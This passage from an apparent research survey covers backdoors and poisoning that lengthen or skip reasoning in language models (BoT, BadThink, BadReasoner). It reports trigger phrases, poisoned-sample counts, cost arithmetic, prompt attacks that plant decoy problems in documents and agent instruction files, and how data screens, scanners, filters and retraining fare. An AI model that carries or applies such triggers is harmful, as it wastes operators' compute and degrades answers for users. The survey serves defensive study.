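Once a language model has written the same phrase several times, it is likely to write it again, and each repetition makes the next one even more likely. An attacker who can start a loop may therefore not have to teach the model to continue it.

This would explain why Gao and colleagues could implant endless repeated letters with a single example but needed far more examples for long, varied prose. It also fits the sudden jump between six and nine copies in BadThink's repetition test. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* provides some independent evidence. With gentle steering, fewer than 1% of responses fell into loops, and the extra length was real reasoning. With strong steering, responses got longer because the model looped, and the extra text added no useful computation.

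None of these experiments measured whether each repetition raised the probability of the next, and strong steering may simply damage a model. The explanation also covers only some of the attacks. BadThink's refined passage ends by itself, and BadReasoner's models add a check or two and then stop. A loop would make either attack fail, because the attacker wants a normal-looking answer at the end.

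### When the poison has to reach the answer

Poison in the thinking trace is less effective when the attacker wants to change the answer. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* studied this by training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason, using 1,000 clean examples and up to 210 poisoned ones. The problem itself was the trigger, so there was no trigger word.

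In one poisoned example, the task is to find the last three digits of a factorial. The trace starts with the factorial, then switches to a supposedly equivalent problem about Fibonacci numbers and solves that instead. The answer is still correct for the factorial question. Other examples link the Fibonacci problem to a third problem and the third to a fourth, so that the model might move through all four.

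With 30 poisoned examples, none of the test traces ended on the wrong problem. This rose to 10.25% with 60 examples and 63.75% with 210. Even with 210, only 14% of the answers were about the wrong problem. Adding a marker made of random characters to the poisoned traces and answers raised this to 19.25%. The researchers think the model treated the marker like a delimiter.

The model noticed the contradiction and argued about it in only 17 of 680 traces. More often it finished the wrong problem and then answered the right one. The researchers point out that their data may have taught it to do this, because every poisoned trace came with a clean answer. *Thought-Transfer* shows that altered traces can still change what the model answers, since 10 of them were enough to put an advertisement in most answers. But an advertisement can appear in an otherwise normal answer, while solving a different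 problem means abandoning the question.

A length backdoor doesn't have this difficulty. An overthinking backdoor succeeds if the trace is long, and it works better if the model ignores the padding and answers correctly. A thinking-skip backdoor removes the trace, which makes the answer worse without any need for false reasoning to influence it. The trace-only study is therefore some of the best evidence that length is an easier target than content. The comparison is confounded, however, because the model in that study also had no trigger word and had to learn a chain of false equivalences.

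### How many poisoned samples?

Attack papers usually report the poisoning ratio, but the number of poisoned samples may matter more. Souly and colleagues tested this at a far larger scale than any of the length attacks. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

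The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison enough to stop the backdoor. One suggested explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

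They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, gave a similar result.

The table compares the numbers in some of the attacks covered so far. Only those for BadReasoner and the gibberish backdoor are approximate minimums, and each attack defines success differently.

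| Attack | Poisoned data | Clean data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoT, nonsense trigger | 40 examples | 360 examples | Skipped thinking on 100% of triggered questions |
| BadReasoner | 40 examples | 100 examples | Two triggers gave longer output than one, on average |
| BadThink | 50 examples | 450 examples | Every triggered trace more than doubled |
| P-DoS, repeated letter | About 50 examples | About 52,000 examples | Triggered outputs averaged 3,886.5 tokens |
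| *Thought-Transfer*, code | 200 examples | 19,800 examples | 98% of scripts used the attacker's library |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |

An attacker may not need poisoning ratios as high as the 0.4 and 0.5 in BoT's main experiments if the number of poisoned samples is what counts. Zhu and colleagues always used a fine-tuning set of 400 samples, so lowering the ratio from 0.4 to 0.1 also cut the number of poisoned samples from 160 to 40. The ordinary phrase "What do you think?" worked badly as a trigger at the low ratio, but that could be because 40 samples are too few for it. An attacker might succeed with 160 poisoned samples in a set of 100,000.

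It may not be this simple. Souly and colleagues used triggers that almost never occur by chance. In a large dataset, "What do you think?" would also appear in ordinary questions with full traces, from which the model would learn that the phrase means nothing special. The researchers also included an equal number of untriggered harmful requests, with refusals, in each fine-tuning set, which made it easy to learn what the trigger was for. An attacker who adds a few rows to someone else's dataset can include such contrasting examples, but the rest of the data will be about other things.

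Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more samples, which they did not test. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a behaviour can be, and closing a trace immediately is similarly simple, so BoT's backdoor seems the most likely of the reasoning-length attacks to need a near-constant number of samples. BadThink has to teach a passage of perhaps 10,000 tokens, and BadReasoner has to teach the model to distinguish one trigger from two. Of the attacks that lengthen text, only P-DoS has worked at a poisoned share near 0.1%, and the models it used don't write thinking traces.

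### No tests with reinforcement learning

The attackers in all these studies implanted length backdoors through supervised fine-tuning or DPO, which let them write the traces that the model imitates. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results from traces that the model writes itself. To control the length of those traces, an attacker would probably have to tamper with the reward, for example by favouring short traces whenever the trigger appears. Nobody appears to have published a test of this for reasoning length. *Thought-Transfer* also used only supervised fine-tuning to poison models, on the grounds that most people who train on community datasets work this way.

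A developer might also download a tampered model and train it further with reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers would discourage the model from skipping its thinking on hard problems, but only if some training questions contained the trigger, since the model would otherwise never show the behaviour during training. Unless the developer also penalised length, an overthinking backdoor would be even more likely to survive, because the model's answers are usually right.

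## What does a triggered request cost, and who pays for it?

The harm from an overthinking backdoor depends on how many extra tokens a triggered request uses and how many requests contain the trigger. Suppose that a service normally generates n thinking tokens per request, that a share f of its requests carries the trigger, and that the inflation ratio is r. The average request then uses

(1 − f) × n + f × r × n = n × (1 + f(r − 1))

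tokens, so the load on the service rises by f(r − 1). The table gives this increase for three ratios, which roughly match BadReasoner on mathematics problems (3.4), BadThink on MATH-500 (17) and BadThink on GSM8K's grade-school questions (60).

| Share of requests with the trigger | r = 3.4 | r = 17 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.24% | +1.6% | +5.9% |
| 1% | +2.4% | +16% | +59% |
| 10% | +24% | +160% | +590% |

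To double the load, an attacker would need the trigger in 42% of requests if a triggered request creates 3.4 times the load of a normal one, but in only 1.7% if it creates 60 times the load.

The last column probably overstates the damage to a real service, because BadThink adds a roughly fixed amount of padding and the ratio of 60 comes from very easy questions. If a service's average trace is 2,000 tokens, 10,000 tokens of padding make a triggered trace about six times as long as the average, so triggering 1% of requests adds 5% to the load instead of 59%.

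The ratio of 3.4 may also be too high, because Yi and colleagues measured it against reasoning that their fine-tuning had probably already shortened.

### An example in dollars

If a trigger adds 10,000 thinking tokens to a request and makes the trace 17 times as long, the normal trace is 625 tokens. A service with a million requests a day would then normally generate 625 million thinking tokens a day, and triggering 1% of requests would add another 100 million.

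Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, put the price of GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive reasoning models, at $270 per million output tokens. At that price, the extra tokens from the attack cost $27,000 a day on top of a normal bill of $168,750, or $2.70 per triggered request. At $1.50 per million, the price of GPT-3.5 in March 2023, the same attack would cost $150 a day.

GPT-5.5 Pro is included only to show the top of the range, since no published method would put a backdoor in it. These are list prices. A company that runs its own model pays for hardware and electricity, which presumably cost it less than it charges customers.

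### How a thinking budget limits the loss

A thinking budget limits r. If the provider allows B thinking tokens per request, a triggered trace can be at most B/n times as long as a normal one. In the example above, a budget of 4,000 tokens would reduce r from 17 to 6.4 and the extra load from 16% to 5.4%. This works even if the provider doesn't know the trigger or that the model has a backdoor.

Low token budgets also hurt honest customers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the original DeepSeek-R1-7B used about 12,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem, so a budget of 4,000 would cut off most of the reasoning that makes the model useful on such problems.

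A budget might also change the kind of harm that BadThink does. Its padding comes before the real reasoning, so a model with a budget of 4,000 tokens would still be reciting the passage when the budget ran out. If the provider forced the model to answer, it would answer without having worked on the problem, much like a model with a thinking-skip backdoor. If the provider stopped the response, the customer would get no answer. BadReasoner's checks come after the solution, so a budget would cut off only the checks. No one appears to have tested either backdoor under a budget.

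The best evidence on caps comes from *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attack that changes only the prompt. The researchers trained a model to write short puzzles that make other models reason at great length. They then simulated a server with eight A100 GPUs that handled requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Ordinary traffic consisted of 100 short factual questions, and they replaced up to 10% of these with puzzles. The table shows the results at 10%. The last column gives the inflation ratio, measured in computing time, that would produce the share in the second column.

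| Cap on response length | Computing time spent on puzzles | Fall in ordinary requests served per minute | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% | 3.4 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% | 6.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% | 12.0 |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% | 16.2 |

Reducing the cap from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens cut the implied ratio by almost 80%, but the attack still took more than a quarter of the server's time. With the highest cap, the puzzles took 20.7% of the server's time when they made up 1% of requests.

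The second and third columns should be nearly equal on a server that handles one request at a time, but they are close only in the first row. The ordinary questions in the attacked runs may have been quicker to answer than those in the normal runs, which could easily happen with 100 questions. The shares are therefore approximate.

### Queues and GPU memory

Most servers work on many requests at once. For each one, the server keeps a record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, in GPU memory to avoid reprocessing all of that text for each new token. The cache grows with the response, and the server can't free it until the response ends. A long trace therefore occupies memory that several short requests could have used.

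Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RECUR*, measured this effect using prompts that push models into repetitive reasoning. They ran each model on a single A100 GPU and gave it as many requests at once as the memory allowed. The 14-billion-parameter R1 model handled 243 ordinary requests but only 30 attack requests, and its total output fell from 4,387 to 557 tokens per second. For QwQ, the number of requests fell from 48 to 6 and the output from 418 to 45 tokens per second.

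Each response from the R1 model still advanced at about 18 tokens per second, so nearly all of the loss came from having fewer responses in progress. A token in a long trace therefore ties up more of a busy server than a token in a short one. The formula at the start of this section counts every token equally, so it probably understates the cost when memory is scarce. However, Wang and colleagues measured the worst case, comparing traffic made up entirely of attacks with traffic that contained none.

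Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, tested a more realistic mixture of attacks and ordinary requests. Their prompts make a model doubt itself from the start of its reasoning. They sent 20 requests a minute, 10% of them attacks, to a local server running a 7-billion-parameter R1 model. The wait for the first token became two to three times as long, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens per second to under 60. When only 1% of the traffic was attacks, response times still fluctuated noticeably.

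In another test on an emulated service, the attack raised the number of requests in progress from 2.2 to 17.4. A limit on output length reduced this to 6.2, still almost three times the normal level. The attack also increased use of the GPU's cache from 0.1% to 17.3%, which left most of it free. A larger model or a busier service would have less spare cache.

All of these measurements used prompts instead of backdoors. Equally long traces require the same work from the server in either case, so the results should carry over to a backdoor like BadThink. None of the backdoor studies measured queueing or the effect on other users.

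### Who pays for the extra tokens?

The loss falls on whoever pays for computation by the token or the hour but charges the person who sends the trigger a fixed fee or nothing.

Under per-token billing, an attacker who buys access to a model and sends it the trigger gains very little, because the attacker pays for the extra tokens and the provider earns money from them. In the example above, the attacker would have to spend $27,000 a day to waste $27,000 worth of tokens. The attack would still slow the service for other customers, and a rival might pay for that, but sending more ordinary requests would have the same effect.

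Under a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that subscription services mostly limit the number of requests, not the tokens per request, so an attacker gets the most from a subscription by making every request as long as possible. If a triggered request adds 10,000 tokens, it takes eight to use up a $20 monthly fee at $270 per million tokens, and more than 1,300 at $1.50 per million. Providers already bear this kind of cost from honest users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that users' politeness to ChatGPT costs the company "tens of millions of dollars".

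Free tiers are the most exposed, because the attacker needs only an account. In Miao and colleagues' emulated service, a limit on requests per user only reduced the number of requests in progress from 17.4 without a defence to 16.4. Blocking the attacker's internet address reduced it to 7.4, but when the attacker kept changing addresses it was 19.3.

Many free or flat-fee applications run on another company's model. Kumar and colleagues note that the developer of such an application pays the model provider by the token, while users pay nothing for extra reasoning. When a request triggers longer reasoning, the developer loses money and the provider earns more.

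Self-hosting is the most likely setting for a backdoor, since a developer who downloads tampered weights will usually run them on machines it owns or rents. Those machines cost the same busy or idle, so a few extra tokens cost almost nothing at quiet times. At busy times they lengthen the queue until the developer adds machines. A 16% increase in load could therefore be free for a developer with spare capacity and expensive for one already running close to capacity.

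An attacker can also make someone else pay by targeting an agent, a system in which a model takes a series of actions, such as opening web pages or editing code, and reads the results as it goes. The attacker puts text where the agent will find it, and the agent's owner pays for the reasoning that follows. Kumar and colleagues did this without a backdoor, using computationally demanding problems. When they hid the problems in the instruction files that coding agents load for particular tasks, the agents used up to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens. Their abstract gives a maximum of 17 times across all their coding tests.

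A backdoor trigger planted in a web page could have the same effect, and it might stay in the agent's context and fire again at each step. An agent that calls the model 20 times would then generate 200,000 extra tokens, which would cost $54 at the price of GPT-5.5 Pro. This is speculative, because the backdoor experiments put the trigger at the start or end of the user's question and never in a document the model retrieved.

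Per-token billing clearly rewards an attacker in one case, when the attacker resells access to other companies' models. Miao and colleagues warn that an untrustworthy reseller could lengthen its customers' responses on purpose. A reseller that charges by the token and hosts a backdoored model could do this by adding the trigger to every prompt. Customers would still get correct answers, but their bills would be unusually large.

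### Hidden reasoning

Customers can't easily check a bill for reasoning they can't see. Kumar and colleagues report that Anthropic, like OpenAI, doesn't show its models' reasoning tokens to end users. They give two reasons for hiding the tokens: the text could distract users, and competitors could use it to train their own models. Two identical answers from the same model can differ greatly in price, and the customer can't see why.

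A customer who receives a count of reasoning tokens can notice a jump, but the cause could be a hard question, wasteful reasoning or a backdoor. BadThink's padding would be easy to recognise in a visible trace because it has nothing to do with the question. If the trace is hidden, only the provider can check for it.

### A trigger that saves computing

A thinking-skip backdoor has an inflation ratio below 1. For DeepSeek-R1-7B on MATH-500, the later version of BoT implies a ratio of about 0.12. If 1% of requests carried the trigger, the service would do 0.9% less work. The harm comes from wrong answers and falls on whoever relies on them.

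Backdoors that shorten reasoning also reverse the billing incentives. A customer who pays by the token gets a worse answer at a lower price, while a company that sells subscriptions collects the same fee and uses less computing. A dishonest host could add the trigger to every request and cut its thinking tokens by 88% while still advertising a reasoning model. It would hardly need a backdoor, though, because anyone who controls the server can insert an empty thinking block, as Zhu and colleagues did by editing a template. The backdoor is more useful to someone who can tamper with the weights or the prompts but doesn't run the server.

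### Why poison a model when a prompt will do?

An attacker who only wants long traces can simply ask hard questions instead of planting a backdoor. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' tests, ten models averaged 11,926 tokens on problems from AIME 2024, compared with 1,158 on simple factual questions. BadThink's trigger adds about 10,000 tokens, so pasting in a competition problem would waste about as much computing as a successful backdoor.

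Several other attacks lengthen reasoning through the prompt alone. OverThink hides decoy problems in documents that the model reads, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights and may never send a request. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, it increased the number of reasoning tokens 13-fold on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts; 46-fold on SQuAD, which asks about a supplied passage; and 12-fold on MuSR, a set of puzzles that need several steps. Decoys hidden in images raised the count at most 2.7-fold.

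The Excessive Reasoning Attack adds an optimised string of tokens to the end of a question. Finding the string requires the model's weights. Kumar and colleagues cite up to nine times as many reasoning steps, but Miao and colleagues got much smaller effects in their own tests. On GSM8K, QwQ's output grew from 991 tokens to 2,748, and the 7-billion-parameter R1 model's grew from 424 to 546. On MATH-500, QwQ wrote slightly less than normal. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that strings of this kind look like gibberish and are easy to filter out. *ExtendAttack* (2025), which Wang and colleagues group with OverThink, is another early method that works through the prompt.

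The attacks from 2026 are stronger. ReasoningBomb's puzzles read like ordinary questions and drew an average of 18,759 tokens from the ten models, about 57% more than the AIME problems. Claude 4.5 averaged 24,701 tokens on the puzzles and 401 on simple factual questions, while GPT-5 averaged 6,783 and 1,232. The researchers did not need the commercial models' weights, because they trained their puzzle-writer on an open model and then sent the puzzles to the others.

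Chatter Attack had the highest inflation ratio of these newer methods. It raised the 7-billion-parameter R1 model's average output on GSM8K from 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times as many, but the ratio on QwQ was only 3.3. The R1 model's accuracy also fell from 99.4% to 70.4% on GSM8K and from 92.5% to 16.4% on MATH-500, mainly because many responses hit the output limit before reaching an answer. This loss of accuracy is a serious drawback for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

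RECUR's prompts are about 1,000 tokens long, and the researchers tested only 20 per model. The prompts worked on closed models that the attack had not used to build them. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, averaged 6,552 tokens instead of 649.

The table compares these results with BadThink's. The tests used different questions and models, so the ratios are only a rough measure of each attack's strength.

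| Attack | What the attacker needs | Test | Average length in tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive Reasoning Attack | The model's weights | QwQ, GSM8K | 991 → 2,748 | 2.8 |
| OverThink | Control of a document the model reads | SQuAD | Not comparable | 46 |
| ReasoningBomb | Ordinary access | Ten models, compared with simple factual questions | 1,158 → 18,759 | 16 |
| RECUR | Ordinary access, once the prompts exist | o1 at high effort, GSM8K | 649 → 6,552 | 10 |
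| Chatter Attack | The model's weights | 7B R1 model, GSM8K | 424 → 13,346 | 31.5 |
| BadThink | Poisoned training data | 7B R1 model, GSM8K | About 160 → 10,000 | 64 |

### BadThink against OverThink

The main argument for a backdoor is reliability. Liu and colleagues compared their backdoor, BadThink, with OverThink, an attack that adds a decoy to the problem instead of a trigger. They tested both on the 14-billion-parameter R1 model with the same mathematics problems. BadThink's traces were more than twice the median normal length in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for OverThink. Nearly all of OverThink's traces were under 3,000 tokens, while BadThink's often passed 10,000.

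The difference on this model is probably real. Wang and colleagues tested a modified OverThink on the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the average trace grew only from 521 to 580 tokens. Miao and colleagues tried four variants on the 7-billion-parameter R1 model and got traces 1.2 to 2 times the normal length on GSM8K.

Liu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that backdoors are more reliable than prompts in general, because they chose a model on which OverThink is weak. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same modified OverThink made traces about 6 times as long on o1 at high effort, 5 times as long on Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than 5 times as long on a version of Grok 4. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that OverThink drew 11,301 tokens from GPT-5, more than any version of their own attack did. Liu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, also attached the decoy to a short mathematics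 question, although Kumar and colleagues designed OverThink for models that read long documents from outside sources.

The evidence weakens the case for using a backdoor. Prompts like OverThink's work poorly on small open models, the ones an attacker can most easily poison, and better on large commercial models, which an outside attacker has little chance of poisoning. Newer attacks such as Chatter Attack and RECUR have also narrowed the gap on open models by producing long traces on them.

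### What the backdoor adds

A backdoor still has some advantages over a prompt. BadThink's trigger is a four-word sentence that reads like a fussy instruction. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that OverThink prompts, which contain long decoys, averaged 1,355 input tokens, compared with 60 for the shortest version of ReasoningBomb. With a very short question, BadThink's whole prompt might be 25 tokens and produce 10,000 tokens of output, an output-to-input ratio of 400. ReasoningBomb's average ratio was 287, so the trigger's advantage over the best prompts is modest.

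A backdoor also lets the attacker ask about anything. A service could stop ReasoningBomb by rejecting difficult puzzles, but this wouldn't stop a triggered request for a recipe if the backdoor works on ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues tested only mathematics. On larger models, BadThink mostly kept the answers correct, but Chatter Attack didn't.

These benefits take a lot of work to obtain. The attacker has to get poisoned data into a training set or persuade a developer to use a tampered model, and then find out which services run the backdoored model. The developer may replace the model within months, and the attacker has to start again. With a prompt, an attacker can start immediately and improve it after each failure.

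An attacker who can poison a model can do more profitable things than lengthen its reasoning. The poisoned model in *Thought-Transfer*, for example, used the attacker's software library in almost all of its scripts, and such a library could steal data from everyone who ran them. An attacker with that option has little reason to lengthen reasoning instead, unless they want to raise a company's costs or slow it down.

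An attacker has more reason to use the thinking-skip backdoor, because plain requests to stop thinking mostly fail, while poisoning provides a natural phrase that works. The attacker still needs a way to get that phrase into other people's prompts.

### No known incidents

No real-world incident of a reasoning-length backdoor appears to be on record. The published examples all come from researchers who attacked their own copies of open models. More broadly, attacks that run up computing costs are a well-established problem. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its top ten for language-model applications. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match this risk with the older attack of economic denial of service, which aims to make a service too expensive to run.

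In their survey of these threats, Zhang and colleagues describe a real disruption that involved no attacker. When DeepSeek released R1, heavy demand and an underestimate of how much computing its reasoning would need overloaded the service. Because long reasoning can cause an outage by itself, a deliberate attack is harder to recognise.

The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful overthinking backdoor leaves the answers correct and looks like a slow server or a run of difficult questions. An operator who found one might fix it and tell nobody. A better reason to expect few such attacks is that a prompt can already waste about as much computing with far less effort.

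## Can such a backdoor be detected or removed?

Nobody appears to have published a defence that reliably removes a reasoning-length backdoor. Most tests of defences come from the papers that introduced the attacks, which tried existing defences on small samples and found that nearly all failed. Zhu and colleagues tested an input filter, a model scanner and extra fine-tuning on BoT. Yi and colleagues tested a system prompt and extra fine-tuning on BadReasoner. Researchers presenting an attack have little reason to adjust a defence until it works, so these failures are weaker evidence than failures found by an independent team. Some simpler measures look more promising but are mostly untested on poisoned models.

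### Screening the training data

BoT's poisoned rows are easy to find in a dataset. A short script can count the tokens between the thinking delimiters, and in BoT's main experiments 160 of the 400 rows have none. In preference data, the script would look for pairs in which the preferred response has an empty trace.

An empty trace doesn't prove that a row is poisoned, because developers deliberately include such rows when they want a model that can answer with or without thinking. A better clue is something that all the rows without traces share, such as the trigger in BoT.

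No check of the answers would catch either overthinking attack, but a search for duplicated text would find the passage that BadThink's poisoned traces share. BadReasoner's traces share no such passage, and they are short by the standards of reasoning data, so a search for unusually long traces would miss them too. The most obvious clue to BadReasoner is the word "TODO" at the end of two thirds of its questions.

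One screen could cover all three attacks without knowing the trigger. For each word or phrase that appears in enough questions, the developer would compute

average trace length with the phrase / average trace length without it

The ratio would be zero for BoT's trigger and well above 1 for the other two. Some harmless phrases would also score highly, because questions that contain "prove that" probably do need longer reasoning, and a few phrases in a large dataset would stand out by chance. Somebody would therefore have to read through the highest-scoring phrases. Hu and colleagues agree that poisoned data tends to leave traces that an audit can find, but none of the three attack papers seems to have tested an audit. Screening also doesn't help a developer who downloads a finished model and never sees its training data.

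### Scanning the finished model

BAIT, a scanner for backdoored language models, tries to reconstruct the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. A model trained to write a fixed sentence after a trigger learns a strong link from each word of that sentence to the next, and the link often shows up even without the trigger. BAIT searches the model's predictions for sequences of words linked this way.

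Zhu and colleagues ran BAIT on 24 models with BoT's backdoor and report that it did not reliably detect them. (Both versions of the study give the same figures for all three defences, so they probably describe one set of experiments.) They attribute the failure to BoT removing the reasoning without changing the meaning of the answer, so the links between tokens look normal. BoT has no fixed target text for BAIT to reconstruct, because only the thinking delimiters are the same in every triggered response and the answer after them differs for every question.

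By the same argument, BAIT might do better on BadThink, whose model seems to output one memorised passage whatever the question. BAIT was designed to find a fixed sentence, and this passage is similar but much longer. BadReasoner has no such passage, and its stock openings, such as "Let's double-check", are common in clean reasoning models too. Nobody appears to have run BAIT on either.

A scanner could also search for the trigger instead of the target. Zhu and colleagues' method for finding strings that switch thinking off could do this, but it would raise false alarms because it also finds such strings in clean models. Trying ordinary phrases would be more informative. A clean reasoning model almost never skips its thinking because a question ends in "What do you think?", so an ordinary phrase that has this effect is strong evidence of tampering.

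This test would take little compute for a thinking-skip backdoor, since the tester only has to see whether the model closes its trace immediately. Testing ten thousand phrases would take ten thousand very short responses. An overthinking backdoor would require much longer responses, and a trigger as odd as BadThink's would probably not be on a list of common phrases.

### Filtering the input

ONION removes suspicious words from a prompt before the model reads it. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a piece of text. For each word, it computes

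suspicion = perplexity of the whole prompt − perplexity without that word

Zhu and colleagues found that ONION caught most of BoT's random triggers but only 7% of the natural-phrase ones. A random token makes a prompt much more surprising, so removing it lowers the perplexity, and ONION gives the token a high score. Deleting a word from a natural phrase such as "What do you think?" makes the prompt less natural, so none of its words scores highly. Zhu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for ONION or BAIT.

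In these results, the random tokens that need less poisoned data are also the ones that a perplexity filter catches. ONION might well flag the rare word "ratiocinations" in BadThink's trigger too.

Perplexity filters also do poorly against prompt attacks written in fluent text. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compares a perplexity filter with its own filter on four attacks that make a model generate excessive text. The measure is F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The perplexity filter scored between 95.77 and 99.19 out of 100 on the three attacks that contain gibberish, but only 36.51 on the one written in fluent prose. SHIELD scored at least 95.32 on all four.

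SHIELD compares each prompt with a collection of known attacks, searches it for known attack fragments, then asks a language model to judge it. These steps take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues tested it only on prompt attacks against clean models and explicitly exclude poisoned models such as those in P-DoS. A backdoor would probably get past all three steps when it first appeared, because a recipe request with a four-word trigger doesn't resemble any known attack or ask for much computation.

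SHIELD's response to a missed attack could be more useful. When a prompt gets through and causes excessive output, a second program runs parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the target model until it finds the smallest part responsible, then adds that part to the collection. If the copy had BadThink's backdoor, this procedure might isolate the trigger after a single long response, and the filter could block it from then on. The procedure would never start for BoT, because BoT's triggered responses are unusually short.

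Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the results. Zhu and colleagues tried it on the strings they had found by search, which work without a backdoor. With ten copies, the strings' success rate on DeepSeek-R1-7B fell from 97% to between 4% and 22.5%, depending on the type and number of changes. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model it fell from 100% to between 14.2% and 84.6%.

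They didn't report the same test on the implanted backdoor. If SmoothLLM changed 5% of the characters at random, "What do you think?" would survive intact in about 40% of the copies, and the model might recognise it in some of the others despite the typos. The defence also changes digits in mathematics questions and needs ten full responses to each question, so it would make little sense against an attack meant to raise computing costs.

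### Retraining the model

Developers often try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model again on clean data. Zhu and colleagues tried this with 50 clean examples on a model with BoT's backdoor, and the backdoor's success rate hardly changed. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BadReasoner's models on 100 new clean examples, with the same settings they had used to implant the backdoor, and the output still grew longer with each "TODO".

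Training on clean examples doesn't teach the model what to do when the trigger appears, because none of them contain it. The backdoored model already handles ordinary questions properly, so there is little to correct. The backdoor would fade only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

These tests are too small to show that clean fine-tuning can't remove the backdoor. Both used fewer examples than the attacker did, and neither paper reports a test with more. A developer who adapts a downloaded model for a real product may train it on thousands of examples, and it is not known whether the backdoor would survive that.

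Zhu and colleagues also designed a defence for this particular weakness, called thinking-recovery training. They fine-tuned a model on normal examples mixed with examples that start by skipping the reasoning and then go back to it:

x → open, close, start of an answer, open, r, close, y

As before, x is the question, r is the full trace, and y is the answer. The aim is to teach the model that an empty thinking block is a mistake it can correct.

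The researchers tested this only on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the smallest model they used. Training reduced how often the model skipped its thinking when the template was edited to insert an empty block, from 100% to 71.2%. The success rate of the strings found by search fell from 100% to 76.8%, and that of the implanted backdoor fell from 100% to 98.2%. This last drop may not be a real change, since the backdoor's success rate on the same model was 97.6% on MATH-500 in the main experiments.

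The edited template always forces an empty block, so the fall to 71.2% must mean that the model reopened its thinking on more than a quarter of questions. It had learned to recover when something outside the model closed the trace. The backdoor was much more resistant, perhaps because the poisoned data also trains the model to write only an answer after the empty block. The recovery examples contain no triggers, so they don't directly counter that training.

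A defender who knew the trigger could train the model on triggered questions with full traces. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, try to get a similar effect without knowing the trigger. They insert many different made-up triggers into questions, including emojis, odd phrases such as "In arcane parlance" and natural ones such as "What do you think?". A clean model then writes responses in which it points out the inserted text, says it will ignore it and answers normally. They train the victim model on these responses, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. Both stages include clean examples to discourage the model from seeing triggers where there are none.

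Truong and Le report that this works well against both backdoors implanted by fine-tuning and poisoned examples placed in the prompt. However, the backdoors they tested insert a wrong step into the reasoning rather than changing its length. Several older defences they discuss are even less suited to length backdoors. Chain-of-Scrutiny, for instance, looks for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer, but BoT leaves no reasoning to compare, and padded traces agree with their answers.

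Critical-CoT might transfer to BoT, because it trains the model to start its response to a suspicious question with something other than an empty trace, which would compete directly with the token BoT depends on. A fair test would need a different trigger, since BoT's own, "What do you think?", is already in the defence's training data. To defend against BadThink, the model would have to comment on the trigger before it started reciting the passage. Truong and Le accept that the model will sometimes flag an innocent phrase, such as a typo, but argue that ignoring the phrase does not harm the answer.

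### Asking for brevity

The simplest defence against overthinking is to tell the model to be brief. Yi and colleagues tried this with a system prompt (an instruction that the developer places before every user's message) that asked the model to solve problems "as concisely as possible". The table compares the results with those from the main experiment on GSM8K. Both seem to use the same question set. Each cell gives the average output length in tokens with zero, one and two "TODO"s.

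| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 135 → 315 → 458 | 139 → 325 → 386 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 142 → 315 → 421 | 152 → 307 → 388 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 136 → 322 → 417 | 136 → 276 → 371 |
| Marco-o1 | 171 → 330 → 427 | 168 → 311 → 411 |
| QwQ | 162 → 313 → 424 | 162 → 303 → 396 |

With two "TODO"s, the instruction shortened the output by only 4% to 16%, so the backdoor clearly survived. Yi and colleagues suggest that it takes precedence over the system prompt. But the instruction didn't shorten responses to ordinary questions, probably because fine-tuning had already made them very short. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a backdoor overrides an instruction that normally works.

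### Limits and monitors outside the model

A thinking budget caps one response at a time, so an agent also needs a limit on the whole task in case the trigger fires again at every step. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put such a limit in a separate program that handles every call an agent makes to a model or tool. Each part of a task gets one allowance of tokens, which the agent can't renew by retrying or changing its plan. Interrupted work can draw on a small shared reserve that is never refilled.

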